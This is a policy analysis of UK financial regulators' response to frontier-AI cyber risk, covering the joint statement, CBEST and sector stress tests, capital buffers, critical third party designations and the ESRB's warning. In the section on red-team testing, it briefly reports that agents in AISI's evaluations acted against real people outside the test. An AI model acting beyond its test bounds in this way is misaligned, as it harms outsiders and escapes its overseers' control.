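The process began in April with AISI's test results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Bank and the PRA had been concentrating on the cyber risk since Mythos appeared, as Bailey (2026) told the Treasury Committee's chair in July.

The authorities first worked through the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), where financial firms and public bodies plan together for disruptions. The Bank and UK Finance chair it jointly. In May, CMORG brought firms together with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, then ran a webinar on how to reduce the risk. The Bank, the FCA and the Treasury published their joint statement the next day.

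| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal effect on firms |
|---|---|---|
| April | AISI publishes test results for the new models | None |
| 14 May | CMORG runs its webinar | None |
| 15 May | The Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issue the joint statement | No new expectations |
| June | CMORG issues written guidance | None |
| 26 June | The FPC endorses the joint statement | None |
| 2 September | The FCA publishes what firms have told it | No new rules, guidance or expectations |
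| November | The Bank, the PRA and the FCA consult on cyber guidance | No new rules |

The response is stronger than the right-hand column suggests, because firms already had legal duties to manage their technology and recover from disruption. The authorities explained in a footnote that their joint statement "brings together and reinforces existing messages" (FCA). Ignoring the statement does not in itself break a rule. But if a bank ignores it and then has a long outage because it never replaced an unsupported system, its supervisor can enforce the older rules, and the bank can hardly claim it was not warned.

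### What the joint statement asks for

The authorities divided their advice into five domains: governance and strategy, software vulnerabilities, third parties, protection, and response and recovery.

Under governance and strategy, the board and senior managers need to understand frontier AI well enough to set priorities and pay for them. Suppose a bank runs its payroll service for business customers on software that the supplier stopped supporting in 2023. The board may have accepted this because few attackers knew the old code well. That reasoning is weaker once a model can read such code quickly, and the supplier will not issue a patch. The board then has to replace the system, isolate it or accept a growing risk. The authorities also told firms to consider insurance, which may cover some of the cost of an attack but would not restore the payroll service.

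The statement asks firms to assess and fix more software vulnerabilities, more quickly and more often, without causing outages. Firms have told the FCA that frontier models also make it harder to decide which flaws matter, because a model can combine several minor ones into a serious attack. For example, one flaw might reveal staff usernames, another might allow unlimited guesses at passwords, and a third might let any staff account read the backup files. A bank that rates each flaw separately could leave all three until last. If it has 200 minor flaws, there are about 1.3 million possible groups of three. Most are harmless, but staff can't check them all by hand.

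To manage third parties, a bank needs a list of the outside applications, services and open-source code it uses. Without that list, it can't tell whether a newly announced flaw affects it. It also has to be ready to install many patches from suppliers in the same week.

Protection means limiting what an intruder can reach, through controls on access, networks and data. The authorities suggested that firms consider automated defences that can work as fast as an AI-driven attack. But an automated defence can itself cause an outage if it misclassifies normal activity as an attack and shuts down a payments server. A bank might therefore let the software lock a suspicious laptop immediately, but require a person to approve disconnecting anything that customers depend on.

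For response and recovery, the statement refers firms to examples of good practice that the Bank, the PRA and the FCA published in October 2025. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2025), these came mainly from large, complex firms, although the regulators thought the principles would often apply more widely. A small building society may have no team to rebuild its systems, and may depend on a supplier that is helping many other clients at once.

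### What supervisors ask a bank

Supervisors keep their findings about individual banks confidential. In the July letter, Bailey described their work only in general terms, saying that they were assessing whether firms were getting better at managing software vulnerabilities, were testing themselves against more severe attacks, and could detect and recover from incidents faster.

The FCA's September review gives more detail about the questions a bank should be able to answer, which Regulation Tomorrow lists. Some concern responsibility, such as who decides how the firm uses frontier AI in its defences and how staff escalate important findings. Others concern capacity, such as where repairs are likely to be delayed and whether the firm can tell flaws an attacker could exploit from those that only look plausible. The FCA also wants firms to ask their main suppliers how they are preparing for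 more patches.

A supervisor who asks about hold-ups can find that a bank is spending money in the wrong place. Suppose that each week the bank's AI model reports 1,000 possible flaws, its security staff can check 200, and its engineers can safely install 40 repairs. A better model or more staff to check its findings would make the bank safer that year only if they picked out the most dangerous flaws more accurately. The bank would gain most from testing and installing repairs faster.

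A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) reports the FCA's findings that firms were discovering flaws faster than they could respond, and that their main challenge was organisational readiness rather than the AI tool. The FCA's review relies on what firms chose to tell it. Firms have a reason to present themselves well, so their admission that repairs were slow is more believable, but the review does not measure how far behind they were.

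Supervisors should get better information from binding rules that the regulators published on 18 March 2026, before the results for Mythos. According to the law firm BCLP, the rules require firms to report serious cyber and operational incidents through a single portal and to provide structured information about the outside suppliers they depend on. The rules apply whether or not an incident involves AI. Supervisors could use the reports to see when several banks have had trouble with the same supplier in the same week, which no bank could see alone.

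### Impact tolerances

The UK's operational resilience rules require a firm to identify its important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, meaning the longest disruption it could allow before the harm became intolerable. The firm must be able to stay within that limit in a severe but plausible scenario. The rules assume that disruption will happen, so a firm can't meet them with strong defences alone.

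Suppose a bank sets a 24-hour limit for restoring a payments service. Its plan allows three hours to contain an attack, twelve to rebuild the system, five to check the data and two to reconnect, a total of 22 hours. If an attacker damages two such systems and the same team has to rebuild them one after the other, recovery takes 34 hours, ten more than the limit, even though the plan for each system would work on its own.

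Judging a disruption only by its length can also be misleading. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments worth £20 billion a day, and after six hours it restores its system for small payments. It can now send 95,000 of the payments, but they are worth only £1 billion. The other 5,000, worth £19 billion, are still stuck, and some of them may be going to a clearing house that needs the money that afternoon. According to Regulation Tomorrow's account of the October 2025 practices, the most advanced firms consider the value and volume of what they cannot process, as well as the length of the disruption.

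Frontier AI affects this duty even though the authorities have not changed the rule. Bailey told MPs that faster and more complex attacks raise the bar for what counts as "severe but plausible". A plan to rebuild one system might have been good enough in 2025 but could be inadequate now. This lets the standard keep up with the technology but leaves firms unsure what they must be able to survive. The Bank has not said how many systems a bank should expect to lose at once. In the April letter to MPs, Breeden mentioned two scenarios published by CMORG's AI Taskforce in which attackers use new AI technologies, but the taskforce wrote them before AISI's results for Mythos.

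The Bank is also considering whether some vital systems need stronger ways to recover. One option is a "bare metal rebuild", in which engineers wipe the machines and reinstall everything from trusted copies in an isolated environment. This is slow, but it removes malicious code that an attacker may have hidden in the old system. Another is a "stand-in facility", a simpler separate system that provides a minimum service in the meantime. For example, it might let customers spend up to £100 a day while their bank works out their true balances. Several banks could share the cost of one facility, but a flaw in it could then affect all of them when they most needed it.

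### Attacking a bank to test it

The authorities also test banks by having specialists attack them. In a CBEST test, one company studies which criminals or hostile states might target the bank and how they work. Another then uses those methods against the bank's live systems. Only a few people at the bank know about the test beforehand, so it shows whether the security team notices an intruder and how it responds. The bank and its supervisor then agree on how to fix the weaknesses.

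STAR-FS uses a similar method, but the firm manages the test with less involvement from regulators, which makes it practical for more firms. CQUEST is a questionnaire in which a firm describes its own defences. It is easy to send to many firms, but a firm can't report a weakness it doesn't know about.

CBEST could provide some of the evidence that AISI's cyber ranges lack, because it tests a real bank with active defenders. Business Quarter reports that the Bank of England is updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do. Testers could, for instance, compare how far a human team gets in a week with and without a frontier model. If the model made little difference at ten banks, the FPC would have good reason to worry less about direct attacks on large banks.

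Letting an AI agent act freely in such a test would be dangerous, however. Agents in AISI's evaluations have acted against real people outside the test, and a mistake in a bank's live payment system could cause the harm the test is supposed to prevent. Testers could have the agent suggest each step and a person carry it out, but that would slow the attack and make the test less realistic. They could also let the agent act freely on a copy of the bank's network, if the bank could build a good enough copy.

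### Stress tests of the whole sector

A CBEST test examines one firm. To see how a disruption might spread, the FPC uses the Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST), formerly called the cyber stress test. Firms receive a scenario, work out how it would affect them and discuss what they would do.

The 2022 test concerned corrupted data in a retail payment system. It found that a bank can reduce harm before it restores payments, for example by extending an overdraft for a few days to a customer whose wages have not arrived. It also found that firms needed better ways to coordinate and communicate during an incident.

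The 2024 test covered wholesale services, which financial firms provide to one another. According to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, firms needed to better understand their role in financial stability and what happens when they disconnect from a payment or settlement system. Suppose one bank reports an intruder, and nine others cut their links to a shared payment system as a precaution. The system still works, but few payments can move through it. The Bank wants firms to assess which connections they can safely keep. The FCA also clarified how the duty to treat customers fairly applies when a firm prioritises payments that matter for financial stability.

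These findings would be useful in an attack that involved AI, because customers need money and banks need to stay connected whatever tool the attacker uses. But firms worked through the scenarios in workshops, where they had time to think. Frontier AI might leave them much less time in a real attack, and staff may make worse decisions under that pressure, especially in the middle of the night.

In July 2025 the FPC approved new aims for the tests, which will cover more than payments and settlement. The Bank will invite all systemic firms to take part in rotation, but participation is voluntary. The 2026 test, which began in April, concerns a disruption at a cloud provider. In October, CMORG ran an industry-wide simulation of a similar failure.

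The Bank will add a frontier AI scenario to the 2027 test. It expects to publish the findings of the 2026 test in the summer of 2027, more than a year after that test began. If the 2027 test takes as long, firms may not see its lessons until 2028, about two years after the results for Mythos. The Bank could publish urgent lessons earlier, or spend a few weeks testing a small part of the problem, such as whether five banks could all install the same emergency patch over one weekend.

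The Bank also tests how the system would cope with financial losses from AI. Its current exercise on private markets includes a fall in the value of AI companies, according to Claims Journal. The exercise can show whether investors and banks would have to sell assets or cut lending, but not whether they could still send payments after an attack.

### Why the capital buffer stayed at 2%

At its June meeting, the FPC found a significant increase in the risk from frontier AI but kept the countercyclical capital buffer at 2%. It explained in the Bank of England's Record of the meeting that UK households and companies had fairly little debt, that stress tests suggested banks could survive much worse conditions than they faced, and that banks were not cutting lending to protect their capital. It did not cite AI as a reason.

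A capital buffer is there to absorb losses. Suppose a bank has £100 billion of risk-weighted exposures and £13 billion of capital, and a cyber attack costs it £300 million in repairs, compensation and lost business. Its capital ratio falls from 13% to 12.7%, and a 2% buffer could cover that loss more than six times over. But if the bank's payment system is still down, its customers can't pay their bills, however much capital it has.

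A higher buffer would also be a poorly targeted way to pay for security. Raising the rate from 2% to 3% would require this bank to hold another £1 billion of capital. If shareholders expect a 10% return and the bank could otherwise borrow at 5%, the extra capital would cost about £50 million a year before tax. The same money would pay for 500 engineers at £100,000 each. A bank with excellent defences would have to hold as much extra capital as an equally large bank with poor ones.

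The best argument for capital is that it helps maintain confidence in a bank. The FPC considers a loss of confidence the most likely way for an operational incident to cause financial instability. Suppose an attack stops a bank's payments, and a rumour spreads that it has lost £1 billion. If the bank has £2 billion more capital than it needs, its lenders can see that it would survive even if the rumour were true. If it has only £500 million to spare, they have good reason to withdraw their money. Capital also makes it easier for a bank to borrow in an emergency, because central banks and other lenders want to know that it is solvent.

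This is a good reason to keep banks well capitalised in general, and it deserves some weight because the FPC proposed a modest cut in capital requirements in November. It is a weaker reason to raise the countercyclical buffer whenever AI models get better at hacking. After an attack on a bank's records, lenders may not believe the figures used to calculate its capital, and a capital ratio may not reassure customers who can't see their balances. Capital can stop a temporary outage from becoming a bank failure, but the bank still needs a way to restore its records and services.

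The PRA can act more precisely by requiring extra capital from an individual bank with weak controls. This would give the bank's owners a reason to fix them. The extra capital is more useful as pressure before an attack than as protection during one.

### Which powers the authorities have used

In its June Record, the FPC made judgements about frontier AI and endorsed the joint statement, but it issued no formal Recommendation or Direction. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026), the FPC "strongly" endorsed the statement. The steps that Business Quarter reports from the November FSR are also informal or preparatory: a future stress test, changes to CBEST, exercises and a consultation.

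The Bank, the PRA and the FCA are consulting until 26 February 2027 on proposed guidance about how their existing requirements for governance, operational risk, resilience and third parties apply to cyber security. Investment Week's *UK regulators set cyberattack expectations as incidents rise* (2026) describes the guidance as helping firms prepare for attacks and recover from them. Shepherd (2026) reports in *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* that the regulators want boards to take responsibility for cyber security.

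Guidance like this can make an existing duty easier to enforce without creating a new one, because supervisors can point to what a competent firm would do. According to Financial News, the regulators published their advice on AI and faster patching in November as non-binding practices, outside the consultation. The AI-specific advice therefore has less force than the general guidance will have, but it is easier to change when a new model makes it out of date.

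### Whether soft action is enough

Speed is the main advantage of soft action. The authorities published the joint statement within weeks of the April test results. The cyber consultation alone will last more than three months, and the regulators must then consider the replies. Regulators can also give advice while a threat is still uncertain. Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026) reports that on 2 December the PRA's chief executive, Katharine Braddick, urged banks and insurers to prepare for possible weaknesses in cryptography, but that the existing deadlines for moving to post-quantum cryptography stayed the same.

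A strict rule could also do harm. Suppose the PRA required every bank to install critical patches within 72 hours. Most banks would probably become safer from attackers, but some would have to skip testing to meet the deadline. A faulty patch could then cause the kind of shared outage the FPC fears. A supervisor who knows a particular bank can let it delay a risky patch if it has isolated the affected system.

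Advice leaves the decision to firms that would not bear the full cost of their own failure. If a bank would lose £20 million in an outage and other people would lose £80 million, the bank has little reason to spend £30 million to prevent one, even though doing so would save £70 million overall. Unlike a letter of advice, a credible threat of enforcement changes the bank's incentives. BCLP argues that UK regulators have not yet fully used their powers over weak cyber security, but expects this restraint to end.

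The joint statement also tells firms to fix flaws more quickly without saying how quickly. A bank that cuts its average repair time from 60 days to 50 has followed the advice, even though attackers may need only five days to exploit a flaw. Supervisors keep their findings secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the advice has worked. Supervisors have good reasons not to name a bank with poor defences, but the PRA could publish the average repair time for large banks without helping anyone to attack them.

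The FPC recognises that many smaller firms lack the staff and money to adapt, and that the cost of cyber security can stop them from growing. It supports shared tools, including a free toolkit from the National Cyber Security Centre, and has welcomed plans by GCHQ, the intelligence agency, for a national defence system that uses AI. Stricter rules would not give a small insurer the money to hire engineers, and might push it towards the same few suppliers as its competitors.

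The FPC has been more forceful about cyber risk before. In 2013 it formally recommended that the Treasury and the regulators work with the core of the financial system to improve and test its resilience to cyber attack. The Bank then set up CBEST, a programme of simulated attacks by approved specialists, which IT Pro's *Bank of England to simulate cyber attacks to test threat response* described at its launch. In 2015 the committee recommended that the regulators make sure the most important firms completed CBEST tests and adopted plans to improve.

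The FPC could do something similar for frontier AI without setting a deadline for every patch. For example, it could recommend that the PRA and the FCA collect the same figures on repair times from all large firms, and make sure that by the end of 2027 each firm has rehearsed losing several systems at once. If the recommendation were made on a "comply or explain" basis, the regulators would have to act or explain publicly why they had not. Firms could still choose how to protect themselves, and the FPC would find out whether its recommendation had changed anything.

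## Whether existing rules reach AI developers and shared providers

The PRA and the FCA can press a bank about frontier AI, but most of their authority stops at the regulatory perimeter, which separates the firms that financial authorities supervise from those they do not. The perimeter includes banks and insurers but generally excludes companies that train AI models, however many banks they supply.

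A company's activities, not its technology, determine whether it is within the regulatory perimeter. A bank that uses AI to approve mortgages is regulated because it is a bank, and its duties on governance, controls and fair treatment of customers also apply to its AI. For this reason, the FCA considers AI to be within its perimeter already, Wiles (2026) reports in *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*. That is true of financial firms' use of AI, but the FCA has no authority over how a developer trains a model or when it releases one.

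### A bank, a cloud company and a model developer

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to spot fraudulent payments. A specialist developer trained the model, and a cloud company runs it and rents it to the bank.

| What goes wrong | What the bank has to do | Outside company that UK financial regulators can hold to account |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's data centre fails | Restore the service within its impact tolerance | The cloud company, if the Treasury has designated it |
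| A new version of the model blocks thousands of honest payments | Switch the model off or go back to the old version, and put things right for customers | The cloud company, if the Treasury has designated it and the regulators' oversight covers this service |
| Criminals use the same model to attack the bank | Detect the attack and recover | None |

The bank is responsible to its supervisors in all three cases, because it must check its suppliers and plan for their failure. The developer has obligations only under its contracts, and the bank's contract may be only with the cloud company.

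A contract gives the developer only a limited reason to be careful. If a bank pays £2 million a year and the contract caps compensation at one year's fees, the developer owes at most £2 million for a faulty update that costs the bank and its customers £50 million. A large bank might negotiate better terms, but a small one usually has to accept the standard ones.

The AI Taskforce of CMORG, the resilience group of firms and authorities, has a Shared Responsibility Model for AI suppliers and financial firms. In the April 2026 letter to MPs, Breeden describes the model as an agreed baseline for managing security risks between them. It should make it less likely that each side leaves a task to the other, but it doesn't bring the developer under supervision.

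### How the critical third party regime works

The FPC began monitoring the risk from shared suppliers in 2017. In 2021 it concluded that firms' growing reliance on a few cloud companies and other critical suppliers could make the system less stable unless regulators oversaw those suppliers more directly. Parliament then passed the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party (CTP). HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) describes the process:

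1. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA recommend a supplier. The Treasury can act without a recommendation but generally expects to have one.
2. If the Treasury sees merit in the recommendation, it writes to the supplier, which usually has three months to respond. The Treasury must also consult the regulators.
3. The Treasury compares the evidence with the statutory test and generally decides within another three months.
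4. If it decides to designate, it makes regulations that name the supplier. Parliament does not debate or approve them.

Under the statutory test, the Treasury may designate a supplier only if it thinks that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. It must consider how important the services are to essential activities, and how many firms use them and of what type. A company that runs software for a single clearing house might meet the test despite having only one client, whereas a company that sends marketing emails for 300 banks does nothing essential.

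The UK's rules for critical third parties (CTPs) took effect on 1 January 2025 but apply to a supplier only after it is designated, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Out-Law News' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* reports that a CTP must follow six fundamental rules, which resemble the high-level principles for financial firms. It must also test its resilience and regularly assess itself, according to Tech Monitor. The regulators can demand information, investigate, and make and enforce rules. They oversee only the services that matter to the financial system, so they can question Amazon about its cloud services but not its retail business.

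Enforcement could be awkward, because regulators who punished a cloud company by barring it from serving banks would cause the disruption they were trying to prevent. Their influence therefore depends largely on information, publicity and the company's wish to keep its financial customers.

The authorities are still settling some basics, including who pays for overseeing cloud providers. They want views on this by 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

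### The nine designated companies

The first four designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026, eighteen months after the rules did. They cover the companies through which Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle serve UK customers (HM Treasury, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*). On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

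Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine designated suppliers. Google and Microsoft develop AI models as well as running clouds, but their designations do not automatically bring those models under oversight. The Treasury tells each supplier which of its services count as material, but its public announcement in July did not list them, so outsiders can't tell whether a bank that rents a model from one of these clouds is using a service that the regulators oversee.

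There is a reasonable case for leaving out the specialist developers for now. The test depends on what would happen if their services stopped, and the FPC found in March that few financial firms relied on advanced AI for their most important work. For example, if a model that drafts meeting notes at 200 banks failed for a day, staff could write the notes themselves.

Banks' reliance on an AI developer could grow faster than the Treasury can act. If the regulators recommended a developer for designation in January 2027, the Treasury would decide in about July on the usual timetable. By then, many more banks might be using the developer's model to screen payments. The regulators could prepare by gathering evidence early and asking banks which services would stop if each major model became unavailable.

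### Small suppliers that many firms share

The government expects to designate only a small number of suppliers, although the law sets no limit. Bailey pointed out in the July 2026 letter to the Treasury Committee that other important technology companies, including some that serve several sectors, may fall below the threshold. The authorities rely on financial firms to manage these suppliers.

Relying on each client to inspect its supplier works poorly when the clients are small. Suppose a software company looks after the policy records of 40 insurers. A thorough security inspection costs £20,000, so no insurer may think it worth paying for alone. If all 40 paid, they would spend £800,000 on nearly identical inspections, and the software company's staff would spend much of the year answering the same questions. A single deeper inspection for £60,000 would cost each insurer £1,500, but somebody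 would have to organise it and the insurers would have to trust the result.

Regulators could also address this problem in two ways that require neither designation nor new powers over the supplier. They could accept a shared inspection as evidence that a firm had checked its supplier. They could also use the information that firms must now provide about their suppliers to find suppliers with many small clients, then ask those clients to rehearse losing the service together.

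Open-source projects are harder for existing rules to reach. A volunteer who maintains code used by 100 banks may have no contract with any of them. Designating the volunteer would make little sense, because they would likely respond to legal duties by stopping the work. Banks and large technology companies could instead pay for the maintenance, which would address the shortage of time and money.

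Bailey also hoped that the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would strengthen other sectors that finance depends on, such as energy and telecoms. For a company that serves both hospitals and building societies, a law that covers suppliers across the economy may be more suitable than a law limited to finance.

### The Treasury Committee's criticism

The Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that examines the work of the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA, began an inquiry in February 2025 and published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* on 20 January 2026. The MPs accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach. According to *AI in financial services* by the law firm HFW, the MPs feared that the regulators were not "doing enough" and were exposing the public and the financial system to harm.

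The MPs recommended that the Bank and the FCA run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for "AI-driven market shocks", and that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. They did not understand why the Treasury had been "so slow to use the new powers at its disposal". They wanted the FPC to monitor progress and, if necessary, make a formal Recommendation to the Treasury.

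The Committee published the replies on 16 April. The Treasury said that existing rules already required financial firms to manage technology risks, and that it expected to make its first designations that year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The FCA pointed to its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers, and to the regime that makes senior managers personally accountable. It also welcomed a government plan to bring AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act, which the communications regulator Ofcom enforces. The plan shows that the government can regulate an AI company without bringing it inside the financial perimeter.

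The Bank rejected the charge most firmly. Breeden listed its surveys, meetings with firms, research on trading agents and principles for managing model risk, and wrote that the Bank would "not hesitate to act when justified". She promised to include AI scenarios in several kinds of stress-testing exercise. She also said the FPC would keep monitoring the designation regime, but did not commit it to making a Recommendation.

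"Wait and see" was an unfair description of the Bank's research but a fairer one of how the authorities used their powers. Most of the Bank's list was monitoring and discussion, and more than a year after the CTP rules took effect, the Treasury had not designated anyone. By December, the Treasury had met the MPs' deadline for the main cloud companies but not for specialist AI developers.

Some of the Bank's evidence was also weaker than it looked. Breeden reported that many respondents to a 2022 consultation saw no regulatory barriers to the safe adoption of AI. That suggests the rules did not stop firms from using AI, but it doesn't show that the rules would contain the risks. Firms also answered before AI agents were a practical concern. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, supported an approach based on guidance and outcomes, led by existing authorities, in its *Response to the Treasury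 Committee call for evidence* (2025). Banks know a lot about how the rules work, but they also benefit from rules that leave them more freedom.

### Breeden's argument about autonomous agents

On 30 June, three months after the letter, Breeden told a European Central Bank conference that the UK's regulatory frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Seers (2026), writing for Reuters, called this a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing frameworks were enough.

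The speech went only a little further than the April letter, which had already said that the Bank was keeping its technology-neutral approach under review. The speech said that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability "may be needed", but proposed no specific rule. The new element was that a Deputy Governor had named a gap in the rules, which leave it unclear how a firm should control decisions that no person approves.

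Breeden thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to approve everything an agent does. If a bank's agents took 200,000 actions a day and a person needed 30 seconds to check each one, the bank would need 208 people checking for eight hours a day, which would cancel much of the benefit of using agents. Tired staff would probably also approve most actions without thinking.

Checking a random 1% of the agent's actions would take about two people. If one faulty update spoiled 500 actions, the sample would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. But a single fraudulent payment would have only a 1% chance of being sampled, so the bank would need other controls for rare, expensive mistakes, such as a spending limit that the agent can't change. A rule that only required human oversight would not specify which of these arrangements was good enough.

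### Technology-neutral rules or rules for AI

The case for technology-neutral rules has four premises:

1. Regulators care about harm to customers and the financial system, whatever tool causes it.
2. Existing rules already make firms responsible for preventing that harm.
3. AI changes faster than regulators can write detailed rules.
4. Out-of-date rules can do harm, for instance by requiring a safeguard that no longer works.

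Regulators should therefore set the required outcome and let firms decide how to achieve it. An impact tolerance is a good example, because it requires a bank to restore payments on time whether a criminal, a flood or an AI agent stopped them.

The third premise is strong. The first CTP designations came five years after the FPC's 2021 conclusion, and a rule written in 2021 for the AI of that time would have been no use for regulating agents. The second premise is the weakest, because a firm can be responsible for a result it has little control over. A bank that rents a model can't inspect how the developer trained it, and a supervisor can't make the developer explain the training.

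The case for specific rules starts from control:

1. Rules work best when they apply to whoever can prevent the harm.
2. With AI agents, control is divided between the customer, the bank, the cloud company and the developer.
3. General rules leave it unclear what each of them must do.
4. Contracts will not settle this well, because many of the costs fall on people who did not sign them.

On this argument, the authorities should say in advance who must do what. When an AI agent pays a fraudster, for example, a rule could divide the loss between the bank and the developer. Each would then have a reason to improve the part of the system it controls.

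The argument's weak point is its third premise. Courts, ombudsmen and supervisors can apply a general duty to a new case, and firms learn from the results. But that takes time, and one faulty agent could affect a million customers before anyone decides the first case. Specific rules also help small firms, because following a clear requirement costs them less than paying lawyers to interpret a broad principle.

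Regulators can combine the two approaches by writing rules for an activity instead of a technology. UK regulators already require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their orders at once, whatever kind of algorithm they use. They could also require any system that makes payments without human approval to have a spending limit, a complete log and an off switch. Such a rule would still make sense if today's language models became obsolete.

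A rule like this would affect the developer only indirectly, through what banks demand from it. Regulating the developer directly would require the Treasury to designate it or Parliament to pass another law.

### Risks that begin at an AI developer

Designating a developer would not deal with the cyber threat that worried the FPC most in 2026, because the statutory test concerns a failure or disruption of services to financial firms. When a criminal uses a model to break into a bank, the model is working normally and the developer's services to banks may be unaffected. The developer of an open-weight model may not provide any services to banks.

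The timing of a model's release determines how long banks have to prepare. If a developer plans to release a model in 30 days and large banks need 60 days to fix the flaws it can find, they will be exposed for at least a month. The FPC can't order a delay, but it can tell the government and the developer how long banks need, which neither can easily find out alone. It could also make a formal Recommendation to either, although neither would have to comply.

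Early access for defenders is easier to arrange. In his July letter, Bailey supported some restriction on the most capable models and said the Bank was in direct contact with leading AI companies. But every organisation with access is another way for the model to leak. If each has a 0.5% chance a year of letting an attacker in, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 10% with 20 organisations and 63% with 200.

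A financial authority could help developers choose those organisations. If 200 banks use the same 20 pieces of software, giving access to the 20 suppliers instead of the banks could protect all the banks with a tenth as many chances of a leak. The banks would still need time to install the suppliers' patches. Breeden warned that attackers can study a published patch to discover the flaw it fixes, then exploit that flaw against anyone who has not yet installed the patch.

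Access is also a matter of foreign policy, because the companies that restrict their best models are mostly American, and a British bank may wait longer for them than an American one. Bailey wanted more progress on international cooperation, since an attack on a bank in one country can disrupt banks elsewhere.

The clearest gap is in incident reporting. Banks have to report serious cyber incidents, but the UK's financial rules do not require this of AI developers that the Treasury has not designated. If somebody steals a model that is good at hacking, banks need to know that day so they can watch for attacks and bring forward urgent repairs. They also need to know if criminals have found a reliable way round a model's safeguards.

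A voluntary agreement could start sooner than a law, but a developer might hesitate to report an incident that could damage its share price or lead to a lawsuit. Confidential reporting to the Bank, the FCA and the National Cyber Security Centre would reduce that worry. A legal duty would still be more reliable, because a developer would be most tempted to stay silent about its worst incidents.

### Whether these decisions belong to governments

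Many people would object that a central bank should not influence when an AI model is released. A release also affects medical research, schools, energy companies and national security, and a committee that looks only at financial stability would give too little weight to the benefits elsewhere. Voters can't remove the FPC's members, whereas ministers answer to Parliament and can weigh all the effects.

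This objection is convincing against letting the FPC decide on releases, but less so against letting it give advice. An AI regulator would not know how quickly the clearing houses can install a patch, and ministers would make a worse decision without that information.

The objection also assumes that somebody in government is ready to decide. When the Treasury Committee asked who led on frontier AI and cyber security in finance, Bailey answered that regulators, government and the security agencies shared responsibility, and he named the Treasury as the lead department for the sector's resilience. Sharing responsibility makes sense for defending banks, but it leaves unclear who would ask a developer to wait.

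The CTP regime suggests a suitable role for the FPC. In 2021 the committee identified a danger outside the regulatory perimeter and said that existing powers were not enough, and Parliament created new ones. The FPC could likewise recommend that the Treasury seek a legal duty for AI developers to report thefts of models and serious failures of safeguards. Ministers and Parliament would still decide whether to impose it.

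## How committees elsewhere assess the same risk

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) adopted a formal warning about frontier AI on 25 June 2026, the day before the FPC agreed its own judgement. Both published their conclusions on 7 July, and both found that frontier AI had made systemic cyber risk worse. Other authorities have different priorities. The ECB's latest stability review puts the prices of AI companies first, and the American council has concentrated on helping financial firms to use AI. Some of these differences come from the evidence each body had, and others from its legal duties or from where the AI developers are based.

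### The European Systemic Risk Board

The ESRB's General Board brings together the ECB, national central banks, supervisors, the European Commission and independent experts. Unlike the FPC, it gives cyber risk a named level. The board raised that level from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). The ESRB's *Outcomes of the 62nd General Board meeting* (2026) reports that, at the same June meeting, the board judged that macro-financial risks had abated after news of an agreement to end the war in the Middle East.

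With separate ratings, readers can see one risk fall while another rises, and can compare a risk's rating with its next one. But the warning doesn't define "severe", so outsiders can't tell what would lower the rating.

Much of the ESRB's evidence came from Britain. *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), the analysis behind the ESRB's warning, used AISI's results for The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network. Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of it on average, while the newest could complete all 32 steps. The FPC had also used AISI's tests, so the two committees' agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The FPC also stressed that the simulation had no active defenders, which the ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) does not mention.

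Like the FPC, the ESRB published three scenarios without probabilities. The FPC's differ in how fast models improve and firms adapt, whereas the ESRB's differ in who attacks and why:

1. Criminals use AI models to rob small banks, investment firms and crypto companies. One bank fails, and worried customers of other small banks move their money to larger ones.
2. Foreign intelligence services spend months inside the networks of large banks and central banks, stealing information. Payments continue normally, but European firms lose business to competitors who know their plans.
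3. A hostile state attacks payment and clearing systems at the same time and spreads false information to frighten the public. It then leaks the model so that criminals can join in.

Only the third scenario causes a systemic failure of vital services. The second, which involves spying, is a useful addition because the FPC's scenarios barely cover it, and an intruder who only reads files today could damage them later. In all three, European institutions lack proper access to the most capable models, so the scenarios can't show how much access would help, even though the ESRB asks for it in the warning.

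The board promised to reassess the subject every quarter. In early December it again warned of dangers to European financial stability. Cyber attacks and AI appeared in the headline of a Greek news report on the warning, iefimerida's *Κίνδυνος τριπλού σοκ για το ευρωπαϊκό χρηματοπιστωτικό σύστημα* (2026).

The ESRB's warning doesn't oblige anyone to act. The board could follow it with a recommendation, and the recipients would then have to carry it out or explain why they hadn't, much like the FPC's "comply or explain" Recommendations.

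The ESRB's scientific advisers took a wider view in December 2025, before the Mythos results. World Commerce Review's *AI and systemic risk* explains that they matched the properties of AI with known sources of systemic risk, then looked for market failures that policy might correct. Finadium's *ESRB warns on five AI features that could amplify systemic risk* reports that the advisers wanted a measured response, possibly including changes to prudential rules.

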